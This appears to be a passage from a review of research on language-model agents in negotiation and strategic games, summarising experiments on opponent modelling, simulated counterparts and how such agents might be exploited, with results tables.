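In those games, a good choice required only one comparison of payoffs. A negotiator also has to decide what to give up, what to ask for in return, and when. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, including the car's price and model, the delivery date and the warranty. Each agent had private priorities, and its score ran from 0 for the worst contract it could sign to 1 for its ideal one.

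The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each case.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

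Sellers scored 0.044 lower when only they were informed, but this drop is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. The drop was only 0.016 when Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model. The buyer's gain is better established, since it was about 0.07 with both models. These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the Qwen sellers' average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when they are informed, and the buyers' average stays at about 0.56.

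The informed agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, about 70% of their inferences about the other side named one of its five most important terms and the right direction. This was a fairly easy test for them because their prompt contained the answers. But uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

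A good negotiator would use this knowledge to trade. If the buyer badly wants a saloon and the seller slightly prefers to sell a truck, the seller should agree to the saloon in return for a higher price. The sellers in the experiment rarely did this. When they gave up their preferred model or interior, the final price was, on average, within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. More generally, when an agent moved its offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, it usually either gained nothing or lost ground on its own priorities in the same turn.

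Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan each offer by naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package that combined the two. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for its old car. The seller replied that it would include accessories if the price for the old car went back to $5,000, which was a sensible trade by itself, as the buyer's was, but undid what the buyer had proposed.

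### Scoring every decision

Kingston, Singh and Blair found in *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026) that smaller models often failed at prediction as well. They tested Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo, three models from 2024 with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five small zero-sum games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. At every decision, they used one prompt to ask the model for an action and another to ask how likely each possibility was for the opponent's hidden cards or other private information.

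The researchers compared these probabilities with the ones Bayes' rule would give if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. On average, the models misplaced 25% to 29% of the probability. An agent that never updated its initial beliefs would have misplaced only about 17% to 23%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some opponents did not play an equilibrium strategy, and a model that correctly adjusted to an opponent that always bet would have received a worse score.

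The models' actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random actions. An equilibrium player would have varied its action with what it saw in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In ten of these, the model always chose the same action from a given set of options, whatever it saw. In the combinations where a model responded to the situation in most of its decisions, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo fell 4 points below it.

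### Simulating the counterpart before each offer

An agent can use its prediction more systematically by testing several offers on a simulated counterpart. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for agents that negotiate with the same counterpart repeatedly. Their method is a form of fictitious play that works with conversation instead of a fixed list of actions.

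1. It reviews the earlier negotiations, thinks of five different strategies, and writes an offer for each.
2. A separate language model reads the same record, summarises how the counterpart behaves, and plays its part.
3. The agent plays out the rest of the negotiation from each offer and makes the offer that led to the best simulated result.

A test of two ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash agents showed the need for such a method. They negotiated 20 times with full access to their history, but mostly did no better in the last five negotiations than in the first five.

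In the main experiment, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 negotiated a price. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Qwen3 (2025) and Llama 3.3 (2024) against opponents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much each method changed the agent's reward score compared with the same model used normally. Most margins of error are between 1 and 3 points.

| Model and role | Longer thinking | Rating five offers without simulation | Simulating within a single reply | Separate simulated counterpart |
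|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama, buyer | not available | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama, seller | not available | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

The separate simulation had the highest average in every row, although the differences for Claude were small compared with the margins of error. Sellers got at least 70% of the benefit by writing five offers and rating them, without simulating anyone. Simulation made a larger difference for buyers. But in a second game, where the agents exchanged resources, Llama did better with other methods when it moved second.

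The method depends on how accurately the second model imitates the counterpart. Liu and colleagues prove that if the reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a simulated result is at most

ε1 + ε2 + … + εn

where each ε is the largest error in the predicted probabilities at one of the counterpart's remaining turns. With four turns left and an error of 0.05 at each, a simulated result could be wrong by 0.2. Two offers could then be in the wrong order even if their simulated results differed by almost 0.4. In practice, the simulations picked the truly best offer more often as the record of past negotiations grew.

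The researchers also instructed the simulated counterpart to respond favourably when it was unsure what the real one would do. This encourages the agent to try new offers and learn from the replies, which makes sense over many negotiations. The chair buyer has only one chance, so this optimism could lead it to hold out for a concession the seller won't make.

### Building an explicit model of the opponent

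*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a diagram of how its opponent makes decisions. After each round, a language model suggests which factors led to the opponent's action. The system adds these factors to the diagram and keeps those that come up repeatedly. To predict the next action, the agent works through the diagram step by step, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

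The researchers tested the method mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one game, each player chooses a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. The table shows how the results changed as they added parts of the method. The opponents also ran on GPT-4o and reasoned step by step.

| What the agent uses | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
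| Direct links from observations to the opponent's action | 30.4% | 19% |
| Intermediate factors as well | 27.1% | 51% |
| Removal of factors that seldom recur | 26.9% | 54% |
| Examples of earlier correct reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

The second addition raised the win rate most, although the first reduced the prediction error most. A small improvement in accuracy can matter a lot in this game because a player only has to be slightly closer than its rivals to win. The diagram also helped other models. When Llama 3 8B used the diagram GPT-4o had built, its win rate rose from 7% to 31%.

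Cao and colleagues call the method causal, but they acknowledge that it infers the links in the diagram from observation and that these may not be real causes. An agent that relied on the links to influence its opponent could make the same mistake as the seller that thought its concessions were winning over buyers.

Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself instead of adding steps around it. Piche and colleagues, whose work is described earlier, showed that training can improve how a language model responds to others, but they did not measure whether the model had become better at using its predictions.

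### Can a counterpart exploit these agents?

In the rock-paper-scissors study, people and models generally won less often against adaptive bots than against bots with fixed habits. To beat an adaptive bot, a player has to reason one level deeper than the bot. The programs that AlphaEvolve found for people and for all four language models lacked this step, because they treated the opponent as if it wasn't modelling the player.

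An agent that always acts the same way is even easier to exploit. Kingston and colleagues compared their models' choices with random play in 180 combinations of model, game, opponent and memory setting. The models did clearly better in 100 and clearly worse in 39. Among the 46 combinations where the test was informative, allowing a little randomness in the models' output reduced the number in which the action never varied with the situation from 16 to 5. But this kind of randomness doesn't produce the probabilities that an equilibrium strategy requires.

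Negotiating agents may be vulnerable to an extreme opening offer. In the car negotiations, the first price mentioned was a strong predictor of the final price, while the importance each agent placed on price was only a weak one. Cosentino and colleagues did not assign the opening prices, though, so their data don't show how much a seller would gain by starting very high.

An opponent might also exploit how a model represents past moves. Fifteen rounds into a game, probes could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's hidden state much more easily than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could cooperate at first, cheat in the middle rounds, and cooperate again near the end, but they did not test this. Experiments described earlier have already shown other weaknesses. Greedy agents exploited GPT-OSS-120B, and some models trusted similarity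 scores based on coin tosses.

Simulating the counterpart seems to offer some protection. Liu and colleagues' agent consistently outperformed opponents that used three other methods of learning from past negotiations, though none of those methods was designed specifically to deceive a simulator.

### Why don't the agents act on what they know?

Training chat models to be helpful may make them too accommodating when they negotiate. In the car experiment, sellers played by Qwen and by DeepSeek both moved their offers towards what buyers wanted. But Qwen's buyers tended to move away from what sellers wanted, despite having the same training. Perhaps selling is close enough to customer service to bring out the helpful behaviour. Helpfulness doesn't explain the preference for the letter A, though. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the internal estimates of Qwen models without this training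 were usually more accurate than their stated ones, but they did not check whether those models acted on their internal estimates any better.

Weak planning is a better explanation for the car negotiations. The agents could propose a sensible trade but not a series of trades that fitted together, and simulating the rest of the negotiation helped agents in a similar task. But planning can't be the problem in a game that only requires comparing two expected payoffs. The models may have done badly in that game because they had to answer with a single letter, without working through the problem first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason before answering and did better, which fits this explanation, but they are also newer and more capable.

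The design of the tests probably exaggerates the gap. Sobotka and colleagues told the models that players might adapt, although the opponent never did. A model that believed this could have had a reason to give up some payoff in the current round to influence later ones. Their results also depended on the prompt. When it described two possible opponents only by their payoffs, Llama chose the best response to the true one 94% of the time. It did worse when the prompt also listed the opponents' strategies. Kingston and colleagues described the opponent as impossible to exploit when they asked for the model's beliefs but not when they asked for its action, so the beliefs and the action may have been about different opponents.

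The car negotiators were under pressure to agree. Their instructions stressed the importance of making a deal and described any deal above the agent's walk-away point as better than none. That point was the worst contract the agent could sign, so almost any offer was above it. But informed agents also had instructions never to give away something the other side valued without getting something in return, and they often broke this rule. Both sides were under the same pressure, so it doesn't explain why sellers gave away more. Researchers could measure its effect by repeating the negotiations with realistic walk-away points and no instruction to reach a deal.
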